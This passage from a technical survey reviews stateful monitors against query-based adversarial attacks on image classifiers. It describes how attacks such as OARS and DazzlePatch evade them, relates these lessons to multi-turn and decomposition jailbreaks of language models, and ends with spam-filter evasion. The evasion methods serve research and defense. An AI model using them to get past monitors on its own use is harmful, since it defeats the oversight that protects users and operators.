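| NES with auto-encoder | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 138 |
| Boundary, unmodified | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | 51 |
| Boundary with auto-encoder | 61% | 34,200 | 240 | 143 |

The best blinded attack cut detections from 6,377 to 97, but mostly by sending fewer queries. Brightening the images did not hide the queries, since the detector still flagged one in 51. Only the auto-encoder made queries harder to recognise, and even then the attacker used up 97 accounts. The same attack triggered only 12 detections against a simpler detector that compared raw pixels, so the first detector's encoder made a large difference.

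Chen and colleagues also estimated how much time or money an attacker would need to use a single account without ever being flagged. They favored the attacker by assuming that he knows in advance which queries the detector would flag. If the service deletes images after 100 hours, the attacker can wait 100 hours each time, but the 97 waits take more than a year. If the service instead keeps the last 10,000 images, the attacker can replace them all by sending 10,000 random ones. Doing this 97 times costs about $1,500 at $1.50 per 1,000 queries, compared with about $20 for the same attack on an undefended service. Storing the images would cost the service at most 14 cents per user per month.

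The $1,500 is better treated as an upper limit. One flush costs $15, so an attacker who can open a new account for less than that would spend less by letting the service close the old one. At $1 per account, 97 accounts would cost $97.

All of this assumes that the service returns only a label. Many services also return a confidence score, and the paper's appendix describes an attack that uses it. To learn the score of an image x, the attacker picks a random direction and sends two images, one at a distance d from x and the other slightly further away, at d + h. If their scores are y₀ and y₁, then:

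score of x ≈ y₀ + (d/h) × (y₀ − y₁)

This works because classifiers often behave almost linearly over short distances. The two images in each pair are close to each other, but the next pair lies in another direction, so the attacker never builds up 50 close neighbours. The researchers confirmed that NES could get past their detector this way.

### One memory for all accounts

Li and colleagues argue that accounts are too cheap for bans to stop attackers. In their example, an attack needed 322 answers. Chen's detector flagged six queries, and each time the attacker continued from a new account. An attacker could avoid every flag by sending only 30 queries from each account.

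In their tests on CIFAR-10, eight attacks that switched accounts succeeded between 85% and 100% of the time, exactly as often as they did with no detector. The detector flagged only 1.0% to 2.1% of the queries, which is close to its maximum of one query in 51, or about 2%. These results are consistent with Chen's, because Chen's unmodified attacks all succeeded too. The two groups disagree about whether an account costs enough to deter attackers.

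Chen's detector is too slow for the obvious remedy, which is to compare each image with everyone's earlier images. With a million images in a single history, it took 12 seconds per query, while the classifier took 50 milliseconds. Blacklight therefore replaces the encodings with short fingerprints that a computer can look up almost instantly.

To make a fingerprint, Blacklight first adds a secret random number to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, and coarsens the image by sorting the results into bands 50 wide. It then lays the values out in a row, 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values, which makes 3,053 overlapping runs. A *one-way hash function* turns each run into a number that can't feasibly be turned back into the run. Blacklight keeps the 50 highest numbers as the fingerprint. If more than 25 of them also appear in the fingerprint of any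 one earlier image, the service rejects the query.

Coarsening the values matters because changing a single value in a run completely changes its hash. By default, NES samples near-copies that differ by up to 0.001 of the full scale. A change that small moves fewer than 1% of the values into another band, so about nine runs in ten keep their hash and most of the fingerprint stays the same.

Choi, Shin and Choi (2023), in *PIHA*, kept the shared store and the refusals but changed the fingerprint. According to Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, PIHA smooths the image to remove fine detail, separates colour from brightness, and hashes the local texture of each block, meaning the pattern of which pixels are brighter than their neighbours. Brightening a whole image evenly leaves that pattern largely intact, so this fingerprint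 should be harder to disguise with the brightening that Chen's attackers used. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues broke all three designs with stronger adaptive attacks.

| | Chen's detector | Blacklight | PIHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | a neural network's encoding | 50 hashes of pixel runs | a hash of local textures |
| What it compares an image with | the 50 closest images from the same account | the closest image from any account | the closest image from any account |
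| Response to a match | closes the account | refuses the query | refuses the query |

If all accounts share one store, an attacker gains nothing by switching accounts, and hashing makes the store fast enough to use. With a million fingerprints stored in about 2 gigabytes, Blacklight took 4 to 8 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image. Comparing each image with only its closest match also removes the 50 queries an attacker could otherwise make before detection, because the second near-copy can already trigger a refusal.

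Refusing queries also makes mistakes less harmful, since an honest user loses one answer rather than an account. But one detection is enough to ban an account, whereas refusals stop an attack only if the monitor catches nearly every useful query. Li and colleagues considered returning misleading answers instead, but judged that this would take more resources and be riskier, since a false answer might happen to be correct. *AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) suggests repeating the answer stored for the earlier, similar image, which gives the attacker no new information.

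### How well Blacklight worked

Li and colleagues ran each of eight attacks 1,000 times against each of three classifiers and 500 times against a fourth. When Blacklight refused every query it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Without Blacklight, the same attacks succeeded 89% to 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. Blacklight flagged more than 96% of the queries from seven of the attacks, usually starting within the first ten queries.

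The Boundary attack was harder to recognise. Blacklight missed about 36% of its queries on three of the four classifiers, yet the attack still failed, even when the researchers allowed it a million queries. This is a little surprising, because if Blacklight missed the same share while it was refusing queries, the attacker would have received about 36,000 answers on CIFAR-10, where the attack normally needs about 6,100. Presumably those answers came from the less useful images, or the attack had no good way to continue after a refusal. An attack designed to work around refusals might do better.

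The researchers tested attackers who knew the design. Those who knew the band width and the run length escaped detection by changing one value in every run of 20 by the width of a band, which changes every hash. But they found no adversarial example in 100,000 queries, because changes that large made the classifier's answers useless for the search. When the defense left out its secret random numbers, attackers could locate the edges of the bands by sending pairs of test images, and up to 25% of their attacks then succeeded.

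Blacklight was weaker against attackers who could accept a more visible change to the image. When the change could be four times the usual limit, Blacklight detected 40% of Boundary attacks on CIFAR-10. Lowering the threshold from 25 matching hashes to 15 raised detection to 95%, with a false positive rate of 0.74% of queries. Detection of HopSkipJump, a faster related attack, stayed at 40%.

A shared store also has to be emptied from time to time, and an attacker can wait for that. Li and colleagues simulated attackers who stopped after each refusal and resumed after the next reset. With daily resets, the fastest attack took 1,092 days. According to an earlier version of the paper (2020), it sent 1,125 queries, or roughly one a day. An attacker with many target pictures could presumably work on them in parallel, so the delay lengthens the wait for each picture more than it reduces the total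 number of pictures attacked.

Honest users also send similar images, which can cause false positives. Blacklight flagged 0.37% of a million ImageNet photographs, and the same share on average across 20 sets of 80,000 Flickr photographs, each set drawn from a different search term. On frames from YouTube videos, the false positive rate rose to 1.74%. The researchers had first removed exact duplicates from the Flickr and YouTube images, including about 6% of the video frames, so a real service might see more matches. However, the service could safely answer exact duplicates, because repeating an answer gives an attacker no new information.

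*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives security camera stills as an example of honest traffic that both Chen's detector and Blacklight may flag. These stills are the image counterpart of matched controls, because the camera's owner, like the attacker, needs answers about near-identical pictures. Even if only 1.74% of frames were refused, a camera sending one frame per second would have about 1,500 refused every day. Under Chen's rule, its owner could lose the account within a minute.

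Li and colleagues also adapted Blacklight to text and tested it against three attacks that repeatedly reworded film reviews until a classifier mislabeled them. Blacklight flagged at least 99.7% of the queries, with a false positive rate of 0.49%, and no attack succeeded. These attacks change a sentence a few words at a time, so their queries are near-copies too. The questions in a decomposition attack differ from one another, so a monitor that looks for near-copies would be unlikely to connect them.

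### Attacks prepared on another model

None of these monitors can detect a search run on another model. An attacker can train a *substitute model* to do the same task as the target, find an adversarial example on it, and send the target only the finished image. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes. An attacker can similarly refine a conversation on a small language model before sending it to a commercial one.

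An attacker who needs the target's answers to train the substitute can send pictures of unrelated things, which a search for near-copies would miss. A monitor also has little to detect if the attacker will accept any misclassified picture. Chen and colleagues note that their classifier was 92% accurate, so an attacker could expect to find an error after about 13 ordinary images.

They measured how well offline attacks work by preparing images on one CIFAR-10 classifier and sending them to another. Up to 73.8% of the images received a wrong label, and 18.8% received the particular wrong label the attacker wanted. They propose a stateless remedy, *ensemble adversarial training*, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples made with several other models. This reduced these rates to at most 16.4% and 1.0%, but raised the error rate on ordinary images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

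## How were the stateful image defenses broken, and has the design recovered?

*Investigating Stateful Defenses Against Black-Box Adversarial Examples* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) broke Blacklight with NES, an existing attack that Blacklight's designers had also tested, by making the random changes between queries larger. Making these changes ten times larger than the default cut the protected CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on attacked images from 82.2% to 6.4%, which is worse than guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 28.0%.

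Making the changes ten times larger usually prevents Blacklight from recognising near-copies because too few of the hashes in their fingerprints still match. The larger changes move about 4% of the pixel values into another band, so only about four pixel runs in ten keep their hash, compared with nine in ten at the default setting. Blacklight refused 95.6% of the queries in successful attacks at the default setting, but only 2.4% with the larger changes.

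The attacker can't keep making the changes larger, because answers about more distant images reveal less about the image he cares about. With changes fifty times the default size, accuracy on ImageNet was back up to 50.0%.

Making Blacklight refuse a query at 15 matching hashes, instead of more than 25, raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the same attack from 6.4% to 76.8%. But Feng and colleagues wrote two attacks that adjusted their spacing whenever Blacklight refused a query. One cut the stricter version's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10, and the other cut it to 8% on ImageNet.

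### What an attacker learns from a refusal

The final version of the paper, *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, turned this idea into a general method called OARS (oracle-guided adaptive rejection sampling). When a monitor refuses near-copies, each decision reveals whether an image is too similar to an earlier one. An attacker can send a picture and then several copies altered by different amounts. If the service refuses the slightly altered copies and answers the heavily altered ones, the attacker learns roughly where the similarity threshold lies, without knowing what kind of fingerprint the monitor uses.

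The attacker then spaces the queries of an ordinary attack just beyond that distance, since wider spacing makes the answers less useful. If the monitor still refuses a query, he replaces it with another that serves the same purpose. Query blinding, the older method from Chen and colleagues, also disguised queries, but it did not use refusals to decide how much to disguise them.

Feng and colleagues added OARS to six existing attacks and tested them against Blacklight, PIHA, Chen's detector and IIoT-SDA, which protects a malware classifier for industrial devices. The defenses stayed on throughout, and the attacker's query total included the queries used to learn the threshold. The table shows the results against Blacklight on 100 CIFAR-10 images. NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA had to produce a particular wrong label, while the other attacks could produce any.

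| Attack | Standard version | Replacing refused queries only | Full OARS | Average queries with OARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0% | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| HopSkipJump | 0% | 0% | 82% | 1,615 |
| QEBA | 0% | 0% | 98% | 1,294 |
| Square | 0% | 0% | 93% | 218 |
| SurFree | 0% | 79% | 81% | 145 |
| Boundary | 0% | 7% | 98% | 3,302 |

The zeros in the "standard" column overstate Blacklight's strength because those attacks stopped at the first refusal. The next column is a fairer comparison. SurFree, which tries random directions, succeeded just by continuing after refusals, but the other five attacks needed to learn the right spacing. The Boundary attack had failed in tests by Blacklight's designers, but with OARS it succeeded on 98 of 100 images.

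Against Blacklight, PIHA and IIoT-SDA, at least one OARS attack reached a 99% success rate on every dataset tested. Some attacks did much worse against Blacklight on ImageNet, where Boundary succeeded 38% of the time and HopSkipJump and QEBA each succeeded 50% of the time. A defender can take little reassurance from these lower rates, because the attacker can choose which attack to run.

OARS also undercuts the earlier estimates of delay and cost. Li and colleagues' estimate of 1,092 days for Blacklight applies only to an attacker who waits for a reset after each refusal, which an OARS attacker doesn't have to do. NES needed about 900 queries against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier and about 1,500 against Blacklight, and the extra queries cost less than a dollar at commercial prices. The largest extra cost was about $18, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet.

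Chen's detector, which closes accounts, required a different approach. The attacker first runs a short test to see whether the service bans accounts and keeps a separate history for each. If it does, he runs a standard attack and moves to a new account after each ban. This took 2 to 21 accounts, depending on the attack, and succeeded at least 98% of the time. Chen and colleagues had counted 97 accounts for their best blinded attack. The two sets of tests are not strictly comparable, partly because some of the newer attacks used confidence scores or counted any wrong label as a success. But HopSkipJump had neither advantage and needed 21 accounts. At $1 per account, the price used earlier, that is $21 per picture.

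### Attempts to repair the old designs

Feng and colleagues tried several repairs. Lowering Blacklight's threshold to 15 matching hashes raised its false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9% of queries, but every OARS attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time by spacing its queries further apart. Changing the length of the pixel runs and the width of the bands left success rates at 80% or higher. Two other image fingerprints, including one Facebook developed, did no better. NES succeeded against them 99% and 96% of the time.

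Running Blacklight and PIHA together held the six attacks to success rates between 63% and 95%. An attacker using OARS doesn't need to know that there are two monitors, only whether the service answered. Running both also adds their false positives together, except that an image both flag counts once.

A service could instead hide its refusals by returning random labels. The researchers did not test this, but they expect an attacker could recognise random answers from their distribution. More awkwardly, the service would mislabel an unaltered picture if an attacker sent it twice and got a random label the second time.

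Hiding refusals would not be enough for Blacklight in any case. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* describes an attack on the similarity measure itself. Blacklight's hashes are a fast approximation of how close two images are, so an attacker can look for two images that are close in fact but far apart according to the approximation. In the paper's notation, D is the true distance, D̃ is the approximation, and the attacker wants:

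D(x, x′) ≤ ε and D̃(x, x′) ≥ δ

with δ much larger than ε. The paper constructs such a pair for Blacklight without much probing of the detector. This is the same weakness that adversarial examples exploit in classifiers, now in the component that is supposed to catch them.

### The trade-off between detection and false positives

All these repairs face the same trade-off. Lowering the similarity a monitor requires to flag an image catches more attacks but also flags more honest users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived a limit on how good this trade-off can be in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*.

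They consider a detector that turns each image x into a list of features H(x) and flags a new image if its features lie within a distance τ of those of any earlier one. They assume that H roughly preserves distances, so that for any two images:

K_L × ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖H(x₁) − H(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U × ‖x₁ − x₂‖

The attacker sends an image, then the same image with random noise δ added. M is the average distance between two ordinary images, and α is the false positive rate, here the chance that two ordinary images match.

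If the detector catches the noisy copy, the two sets of features are at most τ apart, so the images are at most τ/K_L apart. The detection rate therefore can't exceed the chance that ‖δ‖ ≤ τ/K_L.

Meanwhile, any two ordinary images closer than τ/K_U produce a false match. By Markov's inequality, the share of pairs at least that far apart is at most M × K_U/τ, so every other pair is a false match. To keep false matches down to α, the defender has to choose τ ≤ K_U × M/(1 − α). Putting the two steps together:

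detection rate ≤ P( ‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U/K_L) × M/(1 − α) )

A lower false positive rate or larger noise reduces the right-hand side, but the formula is a weak limit in practice. K_U/K_L and 1/(1 − α) are both at least 1, so the distance on the right is never smaller than M. The limit falls much below 100% only if the attacker's noise is often larger than the distance between two unrelated pictures. Li and colleagues found that real attack queries are much closer together than that. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a detector that catches nearly every real attack with few false positives.

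The measurements in the same paper are stronger evidence that Blacklight and PIHA are not such detectors. Hooda and colleagues estimated false positives using samples of a million images from ImageNet and from TinyImages, the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from. For both detectors, catching more noisy copies always meant more false positives, and this tradeoff got worse as the noise grew. On ImageNet, both detectors did poorly once the noise exceeded 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

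The threshold has to keep the false positive rate for each pair of images extremely low, because the service compares each new image with every image in its memory. If the memory holds a million images and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of matching an honest query, about 63% of honest queries will match something.

A high detection rate on a standard attack is weak evidence that a defense works, because the attacker can choose how far apart to space queries after the defender has chosen the threshold. The defender has to measure what an attack achieves when its queries are just far enough apart to avoid detection. A monitor could do well on this test without flagging anything, if it forces queries so far apart that the answers no longer help the attacker. Hooda and colleagues confirmed that wider spacing gives the attacker worse directions to move in. In Feng's tests, though,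 false positives became a problem for Blacklight before wide spacing became a problem for the attacker.

### Detectors built to withstand OARS

A better detector therefore needs a better measure of similarity, or evidence other than similarity between pairs of queries. Three later detectors took these approaches, and their designers reported that OARS attacks never succeeded against them. Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026) retested all three in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*.

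AdvQDet, by Wang and colleagues, improves the measure of similarity. It starts from the image encoder of CLIP, a large model trained to match pictures with captions, and adds a small number of trainable inputs. The training data includes pairs of altered copies of the same picture, as in Chen's detector, and pairs that an attack algorithm has altered further to confuse the encoder. The encoder learns to give the two images in each pair similar encodings, so an attacker has to change an image much more before AdvQDet stops recognising it. Like Blacklight, AdvQDet keeps one memory for all accounts.

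Wang and colleagues tested AdvQDet against seven attacks on five sets of images. None succeeded, and AdvQDet flagged 97% of them within three queries and 99% within five. With OARS added, six of the attacks still failed every time against AdvQDet but succeeded between 37% and 100% of the time against Blacklight. AdvQDet detected even an attacker with a full copy of the encoder within five queries. Storing a hundred million queries would take about 95 gigabytes.

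OARS fails against AdvQDet because it needs some queries to go undetected. When Ali and colleagues ran the attack with 700 queries per image, AdvQDet missed only the first three and flagged the rest. The attacker learned that almost all the queries were too similar, but never found a spacing that avoided detection and was still useful for the attack.

When AdvQDet detects an attack query, it repeats a stored answer instead of refusing. This may not hide the detection, because a service that returns exact confidence scores would return the same numbers twice.

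The other two detectors look at how queries relate over time. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), or QPA, borrows a technique from intrusion detection. It links each new query to the most similar earlier ones, so related queries form a graph. An attacker using OARS can keep every pair of queries below the similarity threshold, but the queries may still form an unusual graph. QPA gives each graph an anomaly score, keeps the most suspicious ones, and uses a trained classifier to decide whether to refuse the query.

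GWAD, which Park, McLaughlin and Alouani published in 2025, examines the changes between queries rather than the images themselves. According to Ali and colleagues, it subtracts each query from the next and measures whether successive changes point in similar directions. It collects these measurements in a histogram, typically over 256 queries, and a classifier compares the histogram with those of known attacks. The idea is that an attack algorithm changes its queries in a characteristic way, whatever image it starts from.

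### The 2026 tests

GWAD failed against the Square attack, published in 2020, which alters randomly chosen squares of the picture. GWAD's designers had limited the total change to the image, summed over all pixels, while Ali and colleagues ran the attack with a limit on the change to any single pixel. With a limit of 0.01, the attack succeeded on 63.8% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and nearly all of the altered images also met the designers' limit. With a limit of 0.05, it succeeded on more than 99%, and GWAD flagged only 0.7% of the queries. GWAD's memory was already full when the attacks began, so a lack of data did not cause the failure.

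The Square attack also did better against QPA when the limit applied to the change in each pixel rather than the total change, succeeding 32.5% of the time instead of 1.0%. QPA flagged about 98% of the queries in the per-pixel setting, but the few it missed were enough for some attacks to succeed.

AdvQDet was harder to beat, so Ali and colleagues designed a new attack for it, DazzlePatch. The attacker places the middle of the target picture inside the border of an unrelated photograph, using a different photograph for every query. The attacker alters only the middle during the search and restores the original border at the end. The borders make the queries look different to the monitor, but the attacker still gets useful answers about the middle. Borders of random noise were far less effective, succeeding on 5% of images, because AdvQDet's encoder is largely insensitive to meaningless patterns.

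The researchers also allowed restarts. If the service clears its memory periodically, an attacker can stop, wait, and try again with different random choices. The table gives the results on 200 ImageNet photographs. In the rows marked "up to 0.09", the researchers raised the limit in steps as the attack stalled. "Stronger Square" alters many squares at once, and "cropping" means the service randomly crops and resizes each image it receives.

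| Detector | Attack | Limit per pixel | Runs | Images broken | Queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPA | Stronger Square | 0.05 | 5 | 67.5% | 20.1% |
| QPA | DazzlePatch | 0.05 | 5 | 54.5% | 3.5% |
| QPA | DazzlePatch | up to 0.09 | 15 | 87.5% | 2.6% |
| AdvQDet | Stronger Square | 0.05 | 10 | 24.5% | 99.7% |
| AdvQDet | DazzlePatch | 0.05 | 10 | 39.0% | 54.7% |
| AdvQDet | Stronger Square | up to 0.09 | 22 | 49.0% | 99.7% |
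| AdvQDet | DazzlePatch | up to 0.09 | 22 | 75.5% | 53.0% |
| AdvQDet with cropping | DazzlePatch | 0.05 | 10 | 21.5% | 69.0% |
| AdvQDet with cropping | DazzlePatch | up to 0.09 | 22 | 49.0% | 68.0% |

DazzlePatch reached 75.5% at the widest limit on image changes. At 0.05, the limit Wang and colleagues had used to test AdvQDet, it broke 39.0% of the images in ten runs. The Square attack is a useful baseline because AdvQDet flagged all but about two of its 700 queries in each run. An attacker can't conduct a search with two answers, so Square's successes are closer to lucky guesses. With more runs and larger changes, those guesses alone broke 49.0% of the images. Hiding the queries behind new borders, as DazzlePatch does, added 14.5 percentage points to the baseline at the original limit and 26.5 at the widest.

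Even so, 39.0% is well above zero. If a service cleared its memory every day, as QPA's designers propose, ten runs would take ten days and 22 runs about three weeks. The attacker in these tests also saw confidence scores. A service that returns only labels would probably slow DazzlePatch down, but the researchers did not test this.

Random cropping, a defense without memory, cut the attack's success rate at the original limit from 39.0% to 21.5%, because it often removes part of the false border. When the attacker used a smaller central patch and up to 5,000 queries instead of 700, the success rate in a single run rose from 11% to 17%.

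AdvQDet's better detection also comes with false positives that Wang and colleagues had not measured. Ali and colleagues counted how often an ordinary image of one kind matched an image of another kind. On German traffic signs, at the threshold Wang and colleagues had used for them, AdvQDet wrongly flagged 72.6% of signs for a speed limit of 80 and 31.8% of signs for 30, but only 0.5% of stop signs. The paper's supplement reports 58% for great white sharks and 6% for lemons in ImageNet, from 50 photographs each. These results cover only selected categories, so they don't give an average false positive rate, but a service that reads road signs could hardly use such a detector.

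A false match is worse when the defense returns a stored answer than when it refuses the query. In the supplement's test on skin photographs, 97.5% of images of basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, matched images of harmless conditions. A user who sent one of these cancer images could receive the stored answer for someone else's harmless spot. Retraining the encoder on skin photographs might reduce the problem, but an encoder that separates similar-looking conditions may also more easily separate an attacker's near-copies.

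The design has partly recovered. On ImageNet, NES with OARS broke Blacklight on all 100 images tested, while AdvQDet still protected 61% of images after ten runs of an attack written specifically against it. But all three claims of complete protection were disproved within about two years of publication, two of them by an attack that was already well known.

### What carries over to conversations

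Stateful monitoring may work against image attacks because the attacker's queries have to stay near one picture. OARS and DazzlePatch loosen this requirement but do not remove it. DazzlePatch still sends the same central patch hundreds of times.

A planned conversation has no such requirement. Each turn can ask for something new, and each answer can be useful by itself, whereas a single label is almost useless to an image attacker. Conversational attacks also need far fewer queries. The OARS attack that needed the fewest queries against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 averaged 145, while the median successful attack in *SEMA-Auto* took two turns, and the decomposition attacks that Brown and colleagues tested used at most twelve calls.

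| | Image attack | Planned conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of each query | to measure a change near one picture | to get a step or a piece of the task |
| Must queries resemble each other? | yes | no, except when the attacker retries |
| Value of one answer | very small | possibly a large part of the goal |
| Effect of spacing queries out | answers become less useful | depends on how the task divides |

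The last row may matter most. When an image attacker spaces queries more widely to evade the monitor, the search becomes less accurate. In a decomposition attack, evasion can improve the results. Brown and colleagues' finer splitting both disguised the pieces and improved the final answers to questions that the model would have refused. In that case, a stricter similarity threshold would push the attacker toward a plan that works better.

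Near-copy detection still has some use for text, because an attacker who replays a conversation until it works sends much the same messages each time. Blacklight at first worked against attacks that reword film reviews. But after Feng and colleagues adapted one of these attacks in the style of OARS, the attack succeeded 78% of the time, although it had to change about a fifth of the words.

The failures of the image defenses carry over to conversation monitoring more readily than the defenses do. GWAD learned the movements of known attacks and missed an old attack under a different limit, so a monitor trained to recognise known escalation attacks could be just as fragile. DazzlePatch resembles padding a conversation with innocent requests, and its results suggest that plausible padding will work better than nonsense. Honest users who ask a language model the same questions as an attacker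 present the same problem as the traffic signs and skin photographs.

Language monitors can use evidence that image monitors lack. The images in an attack are only steps in a search for one that fools the classifier, so Blacklight can only check whether they are similar. Requests to a language model have meanings, so a monitor that reads several of them together can check whether the answers would complete a harmful task, even if no two requests are alike.

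## What did spam filtering gain from remembering senders?

Spam filters, like monitors for language models, judge text written by people who expect it to be filtered. Mail providers and spammers have been adapting to each other since the 1990s, long enough to show which kinds of memory stay useful against an opponent who learns.

The earliest filters looked for fixed phrases. *"In vivo" spam filtering* (Fawcett, 2004) describes a time when spam had predictable subject lines, such as an offer to refinance a mortgage, which mail programs could easily block. When filters began to scan the body of the message too, spammers broke up suspicious words with stray punctuation or invisible formatting code. Some filters then removed these insertions before analyzing the text and counted them as further evidence of spam, since legitimate senders rarely break up words this way.

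Filters could not simply block more mail, because their two kinds of error do very different amounts of harm. Fawcett notes that a spam message that gets through is a slight irritation, while a deleted legitimate message may be a serious loss. If a filter hides even a few important messages, its user has to check the spam folder, and the filter no longer saves much time.

### Adding innocent words

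Statistical filters replaced fixed phrases with word counts. The most popular kind, *naive Bayes*, multiplies likelihood ratios like the monitor in the first section's example, but over the words of one message instead of the requests of one user. It is called "naive" because it treats the words as independent.

Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the odds that a message is spam start at 1 to 1. A message contains "refinance", which is ten times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, "free", which is five times as common, and "click", which is four times as common. These words raise the odds to 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 to 1, and a filter that blocks anything above 9 to 1 stops the message. The spammer then keeps the sales pitch and adds five words, such as "meeting" and "attached", that are each twice as common in legitimate mail. These divide the odds by 2⁵ = 32, which lowers them to 6.25 to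 1, and the message gets through.

This is padding again, and it damages a naive Bayes score even more than it damages an average. Unlike *SafeDream*'s running total, a naive Bayes score has no floor, so every innocent word lowers it by the word's full weight, wherever the word appears.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many words a spammer needs to add to get a message past a filter. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up word weights, but the maximum entropy filter chooses its weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Both blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that Lowd and Meek blamed partly on users' labelling errors.

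Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers had already used them in so much of their mail. Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better, and a spammer could find them by comparing public collections of text, without testing anything on the filter.

A spammer with an account behind the filter could do even better. He takes a message that the filter delivers and changes it, a word at a time, into one that it is known to block, stopping as soon as the filter blocks the result. He now has a message that the filter only just blocks. He then adds dictionary words to it one by one, and any word that gets it delivered is a good word. With more tests, he can also find the strongest good words. The table shows how many added words got half of the blocked spam through.

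| How the spammer chose the words | Naive Bayes: words (test messages) | Maximum entropy: words (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| From public texts | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, but it was much easier to beat by sending test messages because it gave some words very large weights. A filter's accuracy on ordinary mail is a poor guide to how well it will withstand an attack.

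Lowd and Meek considered having the filter give inconsistent answers to confuse spammers who test it, but a spammer can repeat each test and average the results. Looking for lists of unrelated words would not work for long either, since a spammer can copy whole paragraphs that contain the words needed to get past the filter. Frequent retraining was the only defense that helped. Under attack, naive Bayes blocked 63% to 87% less spam than before, and the maximum entropy filter blocked almost none. After Lowd and Meek retrained the filters on mail that included disguised spam, both blocked nearly as much as they had before the attack.

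The disguised spam used for retraining and testing drew on the same word lists, so the experiment shows that the filter can recover from an attack it was retrained on. A spammer with a new list would get through until the next retraining. As Lowd and Meek say, the outcome depends on which side updates faster.

### The filter and the spammer as players

A filter that waits for each attack before responding always lags behind the spammer. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) asked whether a filter could predict the spammer's next move. They modelled the two as players in a game. In one version, the spammer earned 20 points for each spam message delivered and lost one for each word added, so he would never add more than about 20 words. The filter gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for each missed spam message, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for each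 legitimate message it blocked.

The spammer's best move is to find the cheapest set of words that gets a message past the filter, and to send the message unchanged if the disguise would cost more than it earns. A filter that knows this can reason backwards. When a message x′ arrives, the filter considers every original spam message x that the spammer would have disguised as x′, and adds up their probabilities:

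P(x′ | spam, after disguise) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the spammer would send as x′

The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would have sent it unchanged. A message now looks suspicious if it barely passes the old filter and would have failed without a few of its words.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on mail to a linguistics discussion list, which included 481 spam messages. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of them. When the spammer added words to disguise the spam, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while the filter designed to anticipate the disguise missed 93. That filter also blocked no legitimate mail, whereas the ordinary one blocked two messages. Knowing the spammer's strategy helps avoid blocking legitimate mail because a spammer who disguises his messages rarely sends obvious spam, so a message that looks like obvious spam is more likely to be legitimate than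 it seems. The method helped less when the spammer replaced words with synonyms, reducing misses from 408 to 164.

These results depend on generous assumptions. Each player knows the other's costs, the spammer knows every weight in the original filter, and he doesn't suspect that the filter has changed. Dalvi and colleagues also let each side keep responding to the other's last move, and the game never reached a stable state. Spammers used the most effective innocent words so heavily that the filter learned to treat them as signs of spam. When the spammers dropped those words, the next filter no longer counted them as suspicious, so they became useful again. Each new filter in this simulation learned only from the latest round of mail, so a longer memory might have broken the cycle.

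Something similar seems to have happened outside the laboratory. The free filter SpamAssassin scores mail against hundreds of hand-written rules, which its developers revise with each release. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) ran six releases from 2002 to 2009 on 2.2 million spam messages received between 1998 and 2010. Each release's new rules matched less spam after its release date, except for the 2009 release, which was too recent to judge. The January 2007 release matched more rules than any other release on over 65% of the spam from 2006, but on less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

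Some old tricks persisted, however. The use of illegal characters in subject lines rose after SpamAssassin began to detect it. In 2010 the newest release was the best match for only about 60% of spam, and the 2007 release had begun to do better again. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers had returned to an old tactic because the newest rules no longer caught it well. This is a reason to keep old rules in a filter even after spammers seem to have moved on.

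### What it costs to learn a filter

Real spammers rarely know a filter's weights, so they have to learn about it by sending test messages. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many tests a spammer needs to find a message that gets past the filter and differs from the spammer's preferred message by close to the fewest words possible.

The method starts from a legitimate message that the filter delivers and treats it as a heavily changed version of the message the spammer most wants to send. It undoes the changes one at a time, keeping each reversal if the filter still delivers the result. It then tries to replace two changes with a single different one, and stops when neither step works. The final message has at most twice as many changes as it needs to get past the filter. If fewer than half as many were enough, at least one of them would lower the spam score more than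 the two weakest changes in the final message combined, so a replacement would still be possible.

The proof covers any filter that adds up word weights and compares the total with a threshold. The number of tests the attacker needs grows only polynomially with the number of words. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extends the result to a wider class of detectors and shows that the attacker doesn't have to map the boundary between blocked and delivered messages.

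In practice, the disguises usually needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum. When the spammer chose from 23,000 dictionary words, finding a disguise took a median of 261,000 test messages against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. With a list of 1,000 words, it took between 9,000 and 25,000. Some runs failed at the start because changing the words in the body never changed how the filter classified the message.

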